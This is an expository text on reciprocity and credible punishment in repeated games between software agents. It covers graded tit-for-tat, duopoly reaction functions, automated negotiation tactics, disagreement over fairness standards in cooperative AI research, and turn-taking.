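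Suppose both agents use this rule and A sends nothing in round 1 by mistake.

| Round | A sends | B sends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 63% | 0.89 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 86% | 100% | 2.14 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 98% | 100% | 2.02 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 1.98 | 2.01 |

The table shows two separate chains of replies. A's refusal in round 1 leads to B's 63% in round 2, which leads to A's 86% in round 3 and B's 95% in round 4. The other chain starts with B's whole file in round 1 and stays at 100%. A's discounted total is 20, the same as if it had made no mistake. B's is 17, because it never gets back the file worth 3 that it missed in round 1. Under exact copying, the totals would be about 11.1 for A and 8.9 for B.

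If the agents take turns, only the first chain exists, and cooperation returns along the same path. Kamihigashi and Furusawa prove that the same pairs of reaction functions are equilibria whether the agents move simultaneously or alternate.

The 37% is also the probability with which generous tit-for-tat must punish a refusal at this discount factor. Because payoffs here are linear, a guaranteed 37% cut has the same expected value as a 37% chance of complete refusal, and the two rules return to cooperation at the same pace on average. But the graded rule needs no random draw, so a counterpart can check each reply against it, whereas they can learn little from a single refusal about how often a randomising agent punishes.

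Grading the response, like randomising, requires the designer to know δ. If δ is actually 0.8, the best reply to the 37% rule is to send nothing. The negative result of Kalai and colleagues extends to continuous actions, so no fixed reaction function can support credible cooperation here over a range of discount factors. The objection to exact indifference also applies.

### Where the replies settle

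The size of the credible response depends on how δ compares with c/b, which is 1/3 in the file exchange. When δ is below 1/3, an agent would have to answer each cut with a larger one to deter it, and the only equilibrium in reaction functions is to send nothing. At exactly 1/3, the response equals the cut, so plain tit-for-tat is credible. Above 1/3, a partial response is enough. If both reaction functions also follow indifference curves throughout, the replies converge to a single resting point from any start. For example, two agents that begin by sending nothing go on to send 63%, 86%, 95% and 98%.

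Kamihigashi and Furusawa (2010), in *Global Dynamics in Repeated Games with Additively Separable Payoffs*, call this pattern gradual cooperation. Furusawa and Kamihigashi (2011) found a similar pattern in trade policy, where each country gains when the other lowers its tariffs. In the equilibria they describe, one country lowers its tariff unilaterally, the other reciprocates, and the two continue in ever smaller steps. They attribute the process to promises rather than threats, because each reduction brings the prospect of another in return.

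The agents can also settle at less than full cooperation. If both use y = 0.3 + 0.37x, each is again indifferent between all its actions, so the rule is just as credible, but their replies settle at 48% of a file and each earns 0.95 a round instead of 2. They can also end up cooperating unequally. In one equilibrium, agent A sends 37% of a file in the long run while B sends the whole file, so A earns 2.63 a round and B earns 0.11.

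These cases illustrate a folk-type theorem, which assumes that an agent's own contribution always lowers its payoff, as in the file exchange. Kamihigashi and Furusawa show that if both agents are patient enough, any pair of contributions that gives each strictly more than it could guarantee itself is a resting point of some continuous, subgame-perfect pair of reaction functions. At δ = 0.9 the agents can settle at any fractions in which neither sends more than 2.7 times what the other sends. As δ approaches 1, this limit rises towards 3, the ratio at which the more generous agent gains nothing from the exchange. Rules that depend only on the last move can therefore support almost as wide a range of steady outcomes as the general folk theorem allows, but credibility doesn't determine which one the agents should choose.

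It also doesn't guarantee recovery, as a pricing example shows. Two agents sell rival products that cost 2 to make, and an agent that charges p while its rival charges r sells (10 − p)r units. Kamihigashi and Furusawa use demand of this form and assume that the owners value the logarithm of profit, so they prefer steady profits to unstable ones. Each payoff is then ln(10 − p) + ln(p − 2) + ln r, which is additive. In a single round, each agent would charge 6.

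At δ = 0.9, one equilibrium has both agents charging 6.97. If one cuts its price to 6, the other replies with 6.52, and the prices that follow rise slowly back to 6.97, starting with 6.64, 6.71 and 6.75. If one charges more than 6.97, the other doesn't follow. In another equilibrium, both agents charge 7.86, but if one cuts its price by 0.10, the other cuts by 0.24. Prices then fall toward 6, running 7.76, 7.61, 7.31, 6.80, 6.28 and 6.03. Both pairs of reaction functions are subgame-perfect. The higher price is a worse target even if neither agent cuts it, because it earns about 99 a round, compared with 105 at 6.97.

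### When the two actions interact

In most markets, an agent's gain from changing its own price or output depends on what its rival is doing at the time. *Subgame perfect reaction function equilibria in discounted duopoly supergames are trivial* (Stanford, 1986) proves that, because of this dependence, the only credible (subgame-perfect) reaction functions in a general class of duopolies, or two-seller markets, are trivial ones. Each seller takes its stage-game equilibrium action in every round, whatever has happened before. Kamihigashi and Furusawa report that *The Existence of Nash Equilibria in Reaction Functions* (Robson, 1986) also found only this trivial equilibrium in certain duopolies without additive payoffs.

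The problem arises in a market where two sellers each choose how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their combined output, so a seller that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(12 − x − y). In a single round, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 4 and earn 16. Each would earn 18 if both produced 3.

Suppose each seller's reaction function prescribes 3 after some histories and 4 after others.

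| Rival is about to produce | Profit from producing 3 | Profit from producing 4 | Gain from the higher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 1 |

Each seller's next output depends on the other's last one, so all four combinations of 3 and 4 can come up after some history. For the rules to be credible, 3 and 4 must be equally good for a seller whichever output its rival is about to choose. The future loss from producing 4 would then have to equal the immediate gain, which is 2 in one row and 1 in the other. This is impossible because the rival reacts only to the seller's output, which makes the loss the same in both rows. The bidding agents face the same two gains, so tit-for-tat's punishment fails between them too.

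The argument works for any outputs x₁ and x₂ of one seller and y₁ and y₂ of the other. Writing π(x, y) for the first seller's profit, credibility requires

π(x₁, y₁) + π(x₂, y₂) = π(x₁, y₂) + π(x₂, y₁),

which means that payoffs must be additive over the actions the rules actually use. In this market the two sides differ by (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂), which is zero only if one of the sellers always produces the same amount. The other then has no future response to consider, so it produces its best reply to that amount in every round. Its output is now constant too, and the same reasoning applies to the first seller. Both end up producing 4.

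The pricing agents avoided this problem because their owners valued the logarithm of profit. If the owners valued profit itself, the rival's price would multiply an agent's gain from its own price, and Kamihigashi and Furusawa's construction would no longer apply. So a designer can't assume that matching part of a price cut is credible just because prices are continuous.

In a companion paper, *On continuous reaction function equilibria in duopoly supergames with mean payoffs* (1986), Stanford showed that linear reaction functions can support collusion in subgame-perfect equilibrium when sellers don't discount future payoffs and care only about their long-run average. One-round gains of 2 or 1 don't affect that average, so the two rows of the table no longer conflict.

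### Using one's own last action as well

Cooperation becomes possible again when a rule can respond to both agents' last actions. Samuelson (1987) showed this for duopolies in *Non-trivial subgame perfect duopoly equilibria can be supported by continuous reaction functions*, and Friedman and Samuelson (1990) extended the approach to a wider class of games in *Subgame perfect equilibrium with continuous reaction functions*. Under their rules, players respond to a small deviation with actions close to the cooperative ones, and move further towards the stage-game equilibrium after a larger deviation.

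A rule of this kind works for the two sellers at δ = 0.9. Let L be the lower and H the higher of their last two outputs. Each seller next produces

3.5 + 0.8(L − 3.5) + (H − L),

but never less than 3.5 or more than 4. If the two outputs matched, any excess over 3.5 shrinks by a fifth. If they differed, the difference raises both sellers' next output.

When both sellers produce 3.5, each earns 17.5. A seller that produces 3.7 instead gains 0.26 in that round. Both then produce 3.70, 3.66, 3.63 and so on, which lowers the offender's discounted future profits by about 1.46. The injured seller goes along with the punishment because producing less than the rule prescribes would lower its profit at once without speeding the recovery. Both sellers use the same record and move together, so the future loss from overproducing no longer has to be the same for every output the rival might be about to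 choose. In this respect the rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, except that the response varies with the size of the offence.

The sellers aim for 3.5 instead of the more profitable 3 because a proportional punishment would be too weak at 3. Their joint profit peaks at 3 each, so a small increase by both hardly lowers it. If one seller cheated slightly and the other responded in proportion, the cheater would lose very little.

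Friedman and Samuelson (1991), in *An Extension of the "Folk Theorem" with Continuous Reaction Functions*, reach a much wider range of outcomes with a longer record. The players keep a number β between 0 and 1 for the current level of cooperation, along with each player's share of the blame for past deviations. If z is a deviation's one-round gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the pace of recovery, the next level is

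μβ − z + 1 − μ,

or 0 if that is negative. With μ = 0.8, a deviation of z = 0.4 lowers β from 1 to 0.6, after which it climbs to 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80. The players cooperate with probability β and otherwise punish, choosing whom to punish according to the shares of blame. They must all observe the same random signal to do this together.

If the players are patient enough and β recovers slowly enough, these rules form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They can bring payoffs as close as desired to any feasible combination in which every player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Friedman and Samuelson concede that, without explicit coordination, players are less likely to arrive at such complicated rules than at the simpler ones in their 1990 paper. A common protocol for software agents would therefore have to specify the record, the recovery rate and the random signal.

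The case for graded punishment is partly practical. Horniaček, in *Selection of Markov Equilibrium in a Dynamic Oligopoly with Production to Order*, summarises it as the view that punishments should "fit the crime", because people find a drastic response to a tiny deviation unappealing and a gradual return to cooperation looks like rebuilding trust. Agents that often misread prices by a few per cent have a further reason to prefer graded punishment to grim trigger.

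### Concession tactics in automated negotiation

Designers of negotiating software adopted the idea of matching concessions without requiring the punishment to be credible. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents that exchange offers in turn on price, delivery time and other issues until one accepts or time runs out. An agent can base its concessions on the time or resources left, or it can imitate its counterpart within the limits of what it is prepared to accept.

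Suppose a buyer raises its bid from 50 to 55 and the seller's last asking price was 100. A seller that imitates proportional changes asks for 100 × 50/55, or about 90.9. One that imitates absolute changes asks for 95, plus or minus a small random amount that helps the agents get out of a deadlock. A third tactic imitates the change over a longer stretch of past offers.

The choice of measure affects the price. If both agents match absolute changes of 5 and leave out the random part, they meet at 75. If both match proportional changes of 10%, the seller accepts a bid of about 73, because 10% of the seller's higher price is more money than 10% of the buyer's bid. Under absolute matching, a buyer that opens at 30 instead of 50 lowers the meeting point to 65. If neither agent concedes first, pure imitation keeps both at their opening offers.

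Faratin and colleagues tested the tactics in simulated negotiations with short and long deadlines. They concluded that conceding at a roughly constant rate worked best in both settings and that imitation was next best.

The Nice Tit-for-Tat agent, described in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013), instead measures concessions by progress towards the Nash point, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' utilities. It needs a common measure because, when a deal covers several issues, a new offer may be much worse for its sender but no better for the receiver. The agent estimates the counterpart's preferences from its bids and uses them to locate the Nash point. It then works out how far the counterpart has moved towards that deal and moves the same fraction of the way itself.

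For example, suppose the agent values its best possible deal at 1 and the estimated Nash point at 0.7. The counterpart's opening bids were worth 0.2 to the agent, and its best bid so far is worth 0.45. The counterpart has covered half the distance from 0.2 to 0.7, so the agent covers half the distance from 1 to 0.7, which brings it to 0.85. Among the deals worth about that much to itself, the agent proposes the one it expects the counterpart to like best. The method assumes that the two sides should meet at the Nash point, but the counterpart may have a different idea of a fair split.

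The agent reached the eight-agent final of the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which programs bargain in pairs under a deadline without knowing each other's preferences. The winner, HardHeaded, concedes very little until the deadline is close. Agents could not carry what they learned about an opponent into later negotiations, so bargaining hard in one negotiation could not damage an agent's reputation in the next.

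A single negotiation with a deadline also gives an agent much less opportunity to reward or punish its counterpart through reciprocity than a repeated game does. Each round of the file exchange has its own payoff, so an agent that receives 63% of a file has lost something it will not get back. An offer in a negotiation has no payoff until somebody accepts it, so individual concessions earn no return of their own. If an agent responds to a stubborn counterpart by holding firm, the counterpart loses only some time, or the deal itself if neither gives way.

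The deadline also brings back the problem of the known last round. Suppose two agents are dividing a surplus whose size they both know, and one of them will make the final offer. The other should accept any share above zero, since refusing leaves it with nothing. The agent with the final offer can therefore wait and take almost the whole surplus, however much its counterpart has already conceded. But an agent has reason to settle earlier if it doesn't know its counterpart's limits or whether a late offer will arrive in time, and it may learn something from a concession about what the other side would accept.

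Reciprocity has more force across negotiations, where an agent can respond to the deal that the other agreed to last time. Even there, matching works only if the receiver gains more from a concession than the giver loses. When two agents divide a fixed sum every week, each unit that one gives up brings the other one unit, so c/b is 1. No δ below 1 reaches that threshold, so neither agent can credibly promise to reward last week's generosity. If the seller can also deliver a day earlier at a cost of 1, and the buyer values this at 3, they have a concession worth reciprocating.

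## When the parties disagree about what cooperation is

An agent can return cooperation only if it recognises the other agent's move as cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents know which move is cooperative. But when several arrangements would benefit both agents and each agent prefers a different one, an offer that one agent considers fair can look like defection to the other.

A game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently is a bargaining problem. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The usual example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Two software agents face the same problem if they must store shared records in one format, but agent A prefers format X and agent B prefers format Y. A's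 payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses these payoffs for an asymmetric version of the game. Each matched outcome is already an equilibrium of the single round, because a mismatch brings both agents 0 and so neither gains by switching formats alone. Once the agents have settled on a format, they can keep to it at any discount factor without threats. Their difficulty is choosing the format, and a threat to punish defection doesn't help with that.

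### Three standards of fairness

A welfare function scores an outcome by combining the two agents' payoffs. The utilitarian function adds them, and the egalitarian function takes the lower one. The Nash function multiplies the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement, which is 0 here. The agents can also toss a coin both can see and use X on heads and Y on tails.

| Outcome | A | B | Sum (utilitarian) | Lower payoff (egalitarian) | Product (Nash) |
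|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both use Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each function scores a different outcome highest. All three are impartial, in that swapping the agents' names doesn't change the score, so neither agent can dismiss the other's choice as mere self-interest. Impartiality does rule out some demands. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function would score the second higher, because swapping the names turns it into (11, 1), which is worse for both agents than (15, 10).

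In a symmetric version, where the matched outcomes give the agents 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, the coin toss gives each agent 2.5 on average. The total is the same as under either format and the agents get equal shares, so no option scores higher under any of the three functions. Stastny and colleagues therefore expect serious disagreement mainly in asymmetric games.

Even two agents with the same welfare function can disagree, because the utilitarian and egalitarian functions depend on how one agent's payoffs convert into the other's. If one unit of A's payoff counts for a quarter as much, X gives both agents 1, while Y gives A 0.5 and the other agent 2. Y is now best under the utilitarian function and X is best under the egalitarian function, the reverse of before. The coin toss is still best under the Nash function, but that result depends on what each agent could get without a deal. If A could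 get 1 a round elsewhere, in the original units, the best deal under the Nash function would be to use X in three rounds out of four.

### How two fair agents end up punishing each other

Suppose A is utilitarian and always uses X, while B is egalitarian and always uses Y. Both get 0 in every round. Copying the other's last move doesn't help, because the agents then swap formats simultaneously and still don't match. Punishment doesn't help either, because the fixed move that most limits B's payoff is X, and the one that most limits A's is Y. Two agents that punish each other therefore make the same moves as two agents that insist on their own standards.

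In other games, a disagreement can destroy cooperation that was already under way. Suppose that in the file exchange each file still adds 3 to its receiver's payoff, but sending one now subtracts 2 from B's payoff and still subtracts 1 from A's. If both always send, A gets 2 a round and B gets 1. This maximises the sum, and A considers it fair. B thinks the gains should be equal, so it skips every fifth file, which gives each agent 7 over five rounds. Both agents otherwise play tit-for-tat, and each treats a refusal as a defection unless its own standard allows it.

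| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Sends | Sends | 2 each round | 1 each round |
| 5 | Sends | Skips, as its standard allows | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | Refuses, to punish round 5 | Sends | 3 | −2 |
| 7 | Sends | Refuses, to punish round 6 | −1 | 3 |
| 8 | Refuses | Sends | 3 | −2 |
| 9 | Sends | Refuses | −1 | 3 |
| 10 | Refuses | Skips, as its standard allows | 0 | 0 |
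| 11 onwards | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Either standard would have given both agents at least 1 a round for as long as they interacted. The remedies for mistakes work poorly here. A contrite agent accepts punishment for its own offence, but B doesn't believe it has committed one. A generous agent may forgive the skip in round 5, but B will skip again in round 10, and an agent that forgives every skip has adopted B's standard. Matching concessions has the same weakness, since the agents must first agree on how to measure a concession.

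### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

To study this problem in trained agents, researchers have adapted tit-for-tat to games that don't label any move as a defection. In a video game, an agent makes hundreds of small moves, and whether one of them is hostile depends on the situation. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by using an algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), that first learns what cooperation looks like.

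1. Before play, train two kinds of policy by trial and error in a simulator. The cooperative policies maximise the sum of both agents' rewards, and the selfish ones each maximise a single agent's own reward.
2. During play, follow the cooperative policy. At every step, estimate how much more the counterpart gains from its actual move than it would from the cooperative one, and add the difference to a running debit.
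3. When the debit passes a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for k steps, with k large enough for the counterpart's estimated loss to exceed its gain.
4. Clear the debit and return to the cooperative policy.

In the bidding game, a rival that undercuts once incurs a debit of 2. One round of mutual undercutting would only cancel the rival's gain, as with win-stay, lose-shift, so the agent would punish for two rounds. The threshold keeps small estimation errors from setting off a punishment.

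Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the algorithm in a coin-collecting game and a version of Pong. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves, avoided being exploited by defectors and gave their partners a reason to cooperate. But step 1 builds in the utilitarian standard, and the paper leaves open how agents should divide the gains from cooperation when more than one division is possible.

### Testing agents with different standards

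Stastny and colleagues made that standard adjustable. Their version, amTFT(w), trains its cooperative policy to maximise any chosen welfare function w. It also punishes more harshly, using a policy that minimises the counterpart's reward regardless of the punisher's own reward. They had in mind two companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on standards.

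They used four environments, two of them with no room for reasonable disagreement about fairness.

| Environment | Temptation to defect | Competing fair outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid. An agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was of its colour. Both therefore do best by leaving each other's coins alone. The bargaining version offers two coins at a time. The agents can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while a disagreement coin goes to the agent of its colour. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the total but favours one agent. Under a standard that also counts inequality, the disadvantaged agent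 can take a disagreement coin now and then without retaliation, much as B could skip a file under its standard.

The researchers gave amTFT(w) either the utilitarian welfare function or an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the agents' recent rewards. They then compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs. Because no single welfare function could fairly judge the results, they scored each outcome under every function in the experiment and kept the highest score. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one function, and 0 means it is no better than a failure to cooperate.

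In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents that shared a standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. The same happened with a second training method, in which each agent anticipates the other's learning. That method uses no explicit welfare function, but it can still give an agent a standard of fairness that the designer didn't choose. In Bach or Stravinsky, different training pairs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate.

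amTFT(w) failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, it had no way to respond to the other standard and kept failing to coordinate with its counterpart, but it didn't treat that standard as a defection. In the bargaining Coin Game, it classified some fair-minded moves as defections and punished them.

### Agents that can change standards

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which has a set of standards for cooperation and starts by following one. If the counterpart's behaviour fits another standard in the set, the agent draws a new standard at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard in the set.

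The scores below are for separately trained agents in the bargaining Coin Game. The two agents have different roles, so the table isn't symmetric.

| First agent's standards | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent scored 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. When the agents swapped their original standards, they scored 0.92 without any flexibility. This is probably because the standards clash only when the disadvantaged agent is the one that wants compensation. In the file exchange, if A were willing to overlook every fifth file and B thought it right to send them all, both would send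 in every round and neither would notice that they disagreed.

In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. If two agents each draw from the same two standards with equal odds, they agree half the time and need two draws on average to reach agreement. Designers therefore have a reason to include other standards in an agent's set besides their favourite.

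It also gives each agent a reason to weight the draw towards its own favourite standard. Suppose one agent draws its favourite 90% of the time and the other draws evenly. They still agree within two draws on average, but they settle on the first agent's favourite 90% of the time. If both agents draw their own favourites 90% of the time, the chance of agreement falls to 18% per draw, and they need between five and six draws on average. If one agent has only one standard and the other is flexible, they always settle on the first agent's standard.

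Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. In the file format example, suppose that each agent's policy belongs to an equilibrium pair, A's to a utilitarian pair that uses X and B's to an egalitarian pair that uses Y. The best reply to B's policy earns A an average of 2, so A's actual policy can't earn more than that against it. By the same argument, B can't average more than 1. So they get at most 2 and 1, whereas agreeing on X would give them 4 and 1, and agreeing on Y would give them 2 and 2. If B's policy let A average more than 2, it would no longer be an equilibrium policy, because a counterpart could gain by insisting on X.

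Results can be far below that limit. The paper proves that if both policies punish any departure forever, the agents can end up permanently punishing each other, in which case each scores 0 in the format game.

These are early results from small networks. Each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, the set contained only two standards, and the researchers wrote by hand the procedure for switching between them. They also discarded some training runs, including runs of Bach or Stravinsky in which utilitarian training produced the egalitarian outcome. Independent developers would have no such filter, so the scores may understate how often agents with the same nominal standard fail to cooperate.

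### What later work has changed

Learning methods have since become better at steering agents towards a chosen equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) shows that accounting for the other agent's learning can raise the chance of reaching a target set of equilibria. The target comes from an outside criterion such as payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is best for everyone. A bargaining problem has no such equilibrium, so payoff dominance can't be used to choose the target.

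*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) has agents maximise their total payoff, subject to a limit on each agent's regret, which is roughly what it could have gained by acting differently. These limits are meant to discourage solutions in which one agent does all the yielding, but they wouldn't do so in the format game. When both agents use X, B gets only 1, but it would get 0 by switching alone. B therefore has no regret, and the method would choose X.

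Other methods build in a different standard of cooperation. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers negotiating models towards the Nash solution, partly because models trained on human negotiations also learn the power imbalances and poor deals in them. Earlier researchers used a neutral mediator that recommends moves to maximise the agents' total return. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that this may stop working when the collective interest conflicts strongly with individual interests.

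*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why a better learning algorithm can't settle this disagreement. It treats each bargaining solution as a different way to turn two objectives into one, and calls the choice between them "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". In one of its examples, two agents divide one unit. The first agent's utility equals its share, while the second agent is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which both agents get the same fraction of their best possible gain, gives it 0.618. The paper adds that designers also have to specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, but usually leave this implicit.

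The newer methods make agents more likely to reach the outcome their designers selected, but separate designers still have to select compatible outcomes. Agents of different types already bargain by different norms. In the trading game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Bayesian agents pushed for surplus and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and language models accepted most offers. The total surplus could still look much the same, so a designer who checks only totals may miss a difference in norms.

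Developers could narrow the disagreement before deployment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, suggests putting strong norms of impartiality in a model specification that outsiders can audit. In the essay's model, agents may not reach an equilibrium, and if they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of a resource, each falls back on its outside option. Impartiality alone would not have prevented the clash over file formats, because all three standards were impartial. A specification would also have to name a standard or a way of choosing one.

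### Taking turns

Taking turns is one such way, and it requires no welfare function. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, two agents that alternate between the formats average 2.5 each, the same as if they chose by flipping a shared coin.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies turn-taking between agents that schedule household appliances. In its example, two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance during the same ten hours. If both do, the extra demand raises the price and each pays $500. If one moves to the other half of the day, it pays $250 for electricity and bears $300 in inconvenience, while the other pays $250. If they took turns, they would average $400 each.

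The simplified game measures costs, so lower numbers are better. p, which is between 0 and 1, is how much more moving away costs than putting up with the congestion. In the household example, it is 0.2.

| | B keeps its preferred time | B moves away |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its preferred time | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
| A moves away | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

An agent does better by keeping its preferred time whatever the other does, so this game requires deterrence as well as coordination. Perera and colleagues examined the eight deterministic rules that respond only to the other agent's last move. In the cooperative equilibria, both agents copy the other's last move, but one opens by keeping its preferred time and the other by moving away, so they alternate for ever. This is the best outcome available in this game, although in the prisoner's dilemma the same pattern is the cycle of retaliation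 that ruins tit-for-tat's performance after a mistake.

None of these rules works as a default policy, because each fails when both agents use it. Two agents using the first rule keep their preferred times in every round and lose 1 each. Two agents using the second always move away together and lose 2 + p each, the worst outcome in the table. The agents therefore need something that tells them apart, such as a serial number or a public coin toss.

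If the agents take turns, the one that moves first loses a total of (1 + p)/(1 − δ²), compared with 1/(1 − δ) if both always keep their preferred time. It gains from taking turns only if p is less than δ. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the first mover loses about 7.9 and the other agent about 7.1, while each would lose 10 without turns.

As with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, the threat behind this arrangement isn't credible. If an agent refuses to move on its turn, copying makes both agents keep their preferred times forever. But whenever p is less than δ, the injured agent would rather move itself and restart the alternation, and the agent that refused would then have avoided the loss p. A shared record of whose turn it is solves this. If an agent refuses, the next round is still that agent's turn, and the other keeps its preferred time until the first one moves. Refusing then only postpones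 the loss, and no agent gains from a one-shot deviation after any history as long as p is no larger than δ.

Agents may not discover turn-taking on their own. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations in which more successful rules spread, with p = 0.5. At δ = 0.51, most of the 1,000 runs ended with everyone keeping their preferred time, and at δ = 0.95 more of them ended in turn-taking. The researchers then gave agents a bonus during learning for having made a sacrifice in periods when their own costs and everyone else's were below average. An agent can tell when costs are below average from total demand and prices, without knowing anyone's preferences. With the bonus, the populations learned to take turns even at δ = 0.51, which cut costs by about 25%. When only one population had the bonus, both paid less than if neither had it. At low δ, however, the population without the bonus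 gained more, because the other was more likely to move first.

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, found that ordinary measures of fairness can hide a failure to take turns. They had between two and ten agents compete repeatedly for a single prize, using Q-learning, a basic form of trial-and-error learning. The agents' rewards often scored above 0.9 for fairness, yet the agents did worse than ones that moved at random on all six of the paper's measures of alternation, by up to 92%. If one agent wins the first fifty rounds and another wins the next fifty, their totals are equal even though they never took turns. The paper also describes Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment on a related game, in which pairs of people took turns much more often when they could watch each other's movements before committing themselves.

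Agents that alternate can still fail to cooperate if they do it in step. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play ten rounds of chicken. Without messages, both copies switched moves every round in 583 of 600 pairings, but in 88% of those they gave way together in one round and insisted together in the next.

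### When the stakes are unequal

Agents can also disagree about turn-taking as a standard of cooperation, because equal turns don't bring equal gains if one agent has more at stake. In the asymmetric format game, alternating gives A an average of 3 and B 1.5. The Nash function selects this outcome, but an egalitarian B can still object that it would get 2 if both always used Y.

With larger differences, one side may refuse equal turns altogether. Suppose household A loses 1.2 each time it moves away, household B loses 2.2, and both are very patient. With equal turns, A loses an average of 0.6 a round and B loses 1.1. B would never agree to this, because it loses only 1 a round if neither ever moves. If B moves in only one round out of five and A moves in the other four, A loses an average of 0.96 and B loses 0.44, so both do better than if neither moves.

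Both agents do better than under congestion if B moves between about 17% and 45% of the time and A moves the rest of the time. The utilitarian standard favours the lower end of that range because moving costs A less, while equal costs require B to move about 35% of the time. The agents therefore have to bargain again, and a rule that copies the other's last move can't produce any of these unequal schedules. Their combined cost would be lowest, at 1.2, if A moved every time. Both would gain if B paid A between 0.2 and 1 a round to do this, but they would still have to agree on the amount.

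## Whether an agent that can commit needs credible punishment

After a defection, a patient tit-for-tat agent would do better to forgive than to punish, so the rule is not subgame perfect. But a deployed policy is a program. If it is coded to answer every undercut with an undercut, it will do so whether or not this is profitable at the time, and a rival that knows this does best to hold its price. On this view, designers make the only real decision when they choose their programs. A Nash equilibrium between programs would then be enough, without checking whether each punishment is worth carrying out.

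### Equilibrium between programs

Clifton and Riché distinguish two games in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*. In the base game, agents choose moves. In the learning game, each agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) submits a learning algorithm and receives the long-run average reward that the algorithm earns. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game.

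Clifton and Riché's algorithms divide time into blocks. In each block, the algorithm learns and plays the policy that maximises an agreed welfare function, unless the counterpart departed from the cooperative scheme in the previous block, in which case it learns and plays a policy that holds the counterpart's reward down. Clifton and Riché prove that, under some technical assumptions, two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium if each can verify that the other is following the scheme. Where agents can't verify this, a version called L-TFT applies a statistical test to the counterpart's moves to infer whether it is following the scheme. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of L-TFT learned to cooperate, and L-TFT punished a learner that pursued only its own reward.

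Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe programs that read each other's source code before playing one round. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies are in equilibrium, but one extra line of code in either would end the cooperation. A less fragile program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. Two copies don't simulate each other forever, because each level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping with cooperation.

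εGroundedFairBot is in effect generous tit-for-tat, except that it responds to the other program's predicted move instead of its last one. In a single round of the file exchange with ε = 0.01, a program that always refuses receives a file 1% of the time and so earns 0.03 on average, while one that always sends earns 2. Sending is the best reply as long as ε is at most 2/3, which is also the limit on forgiveness in the repeated game without discounting.

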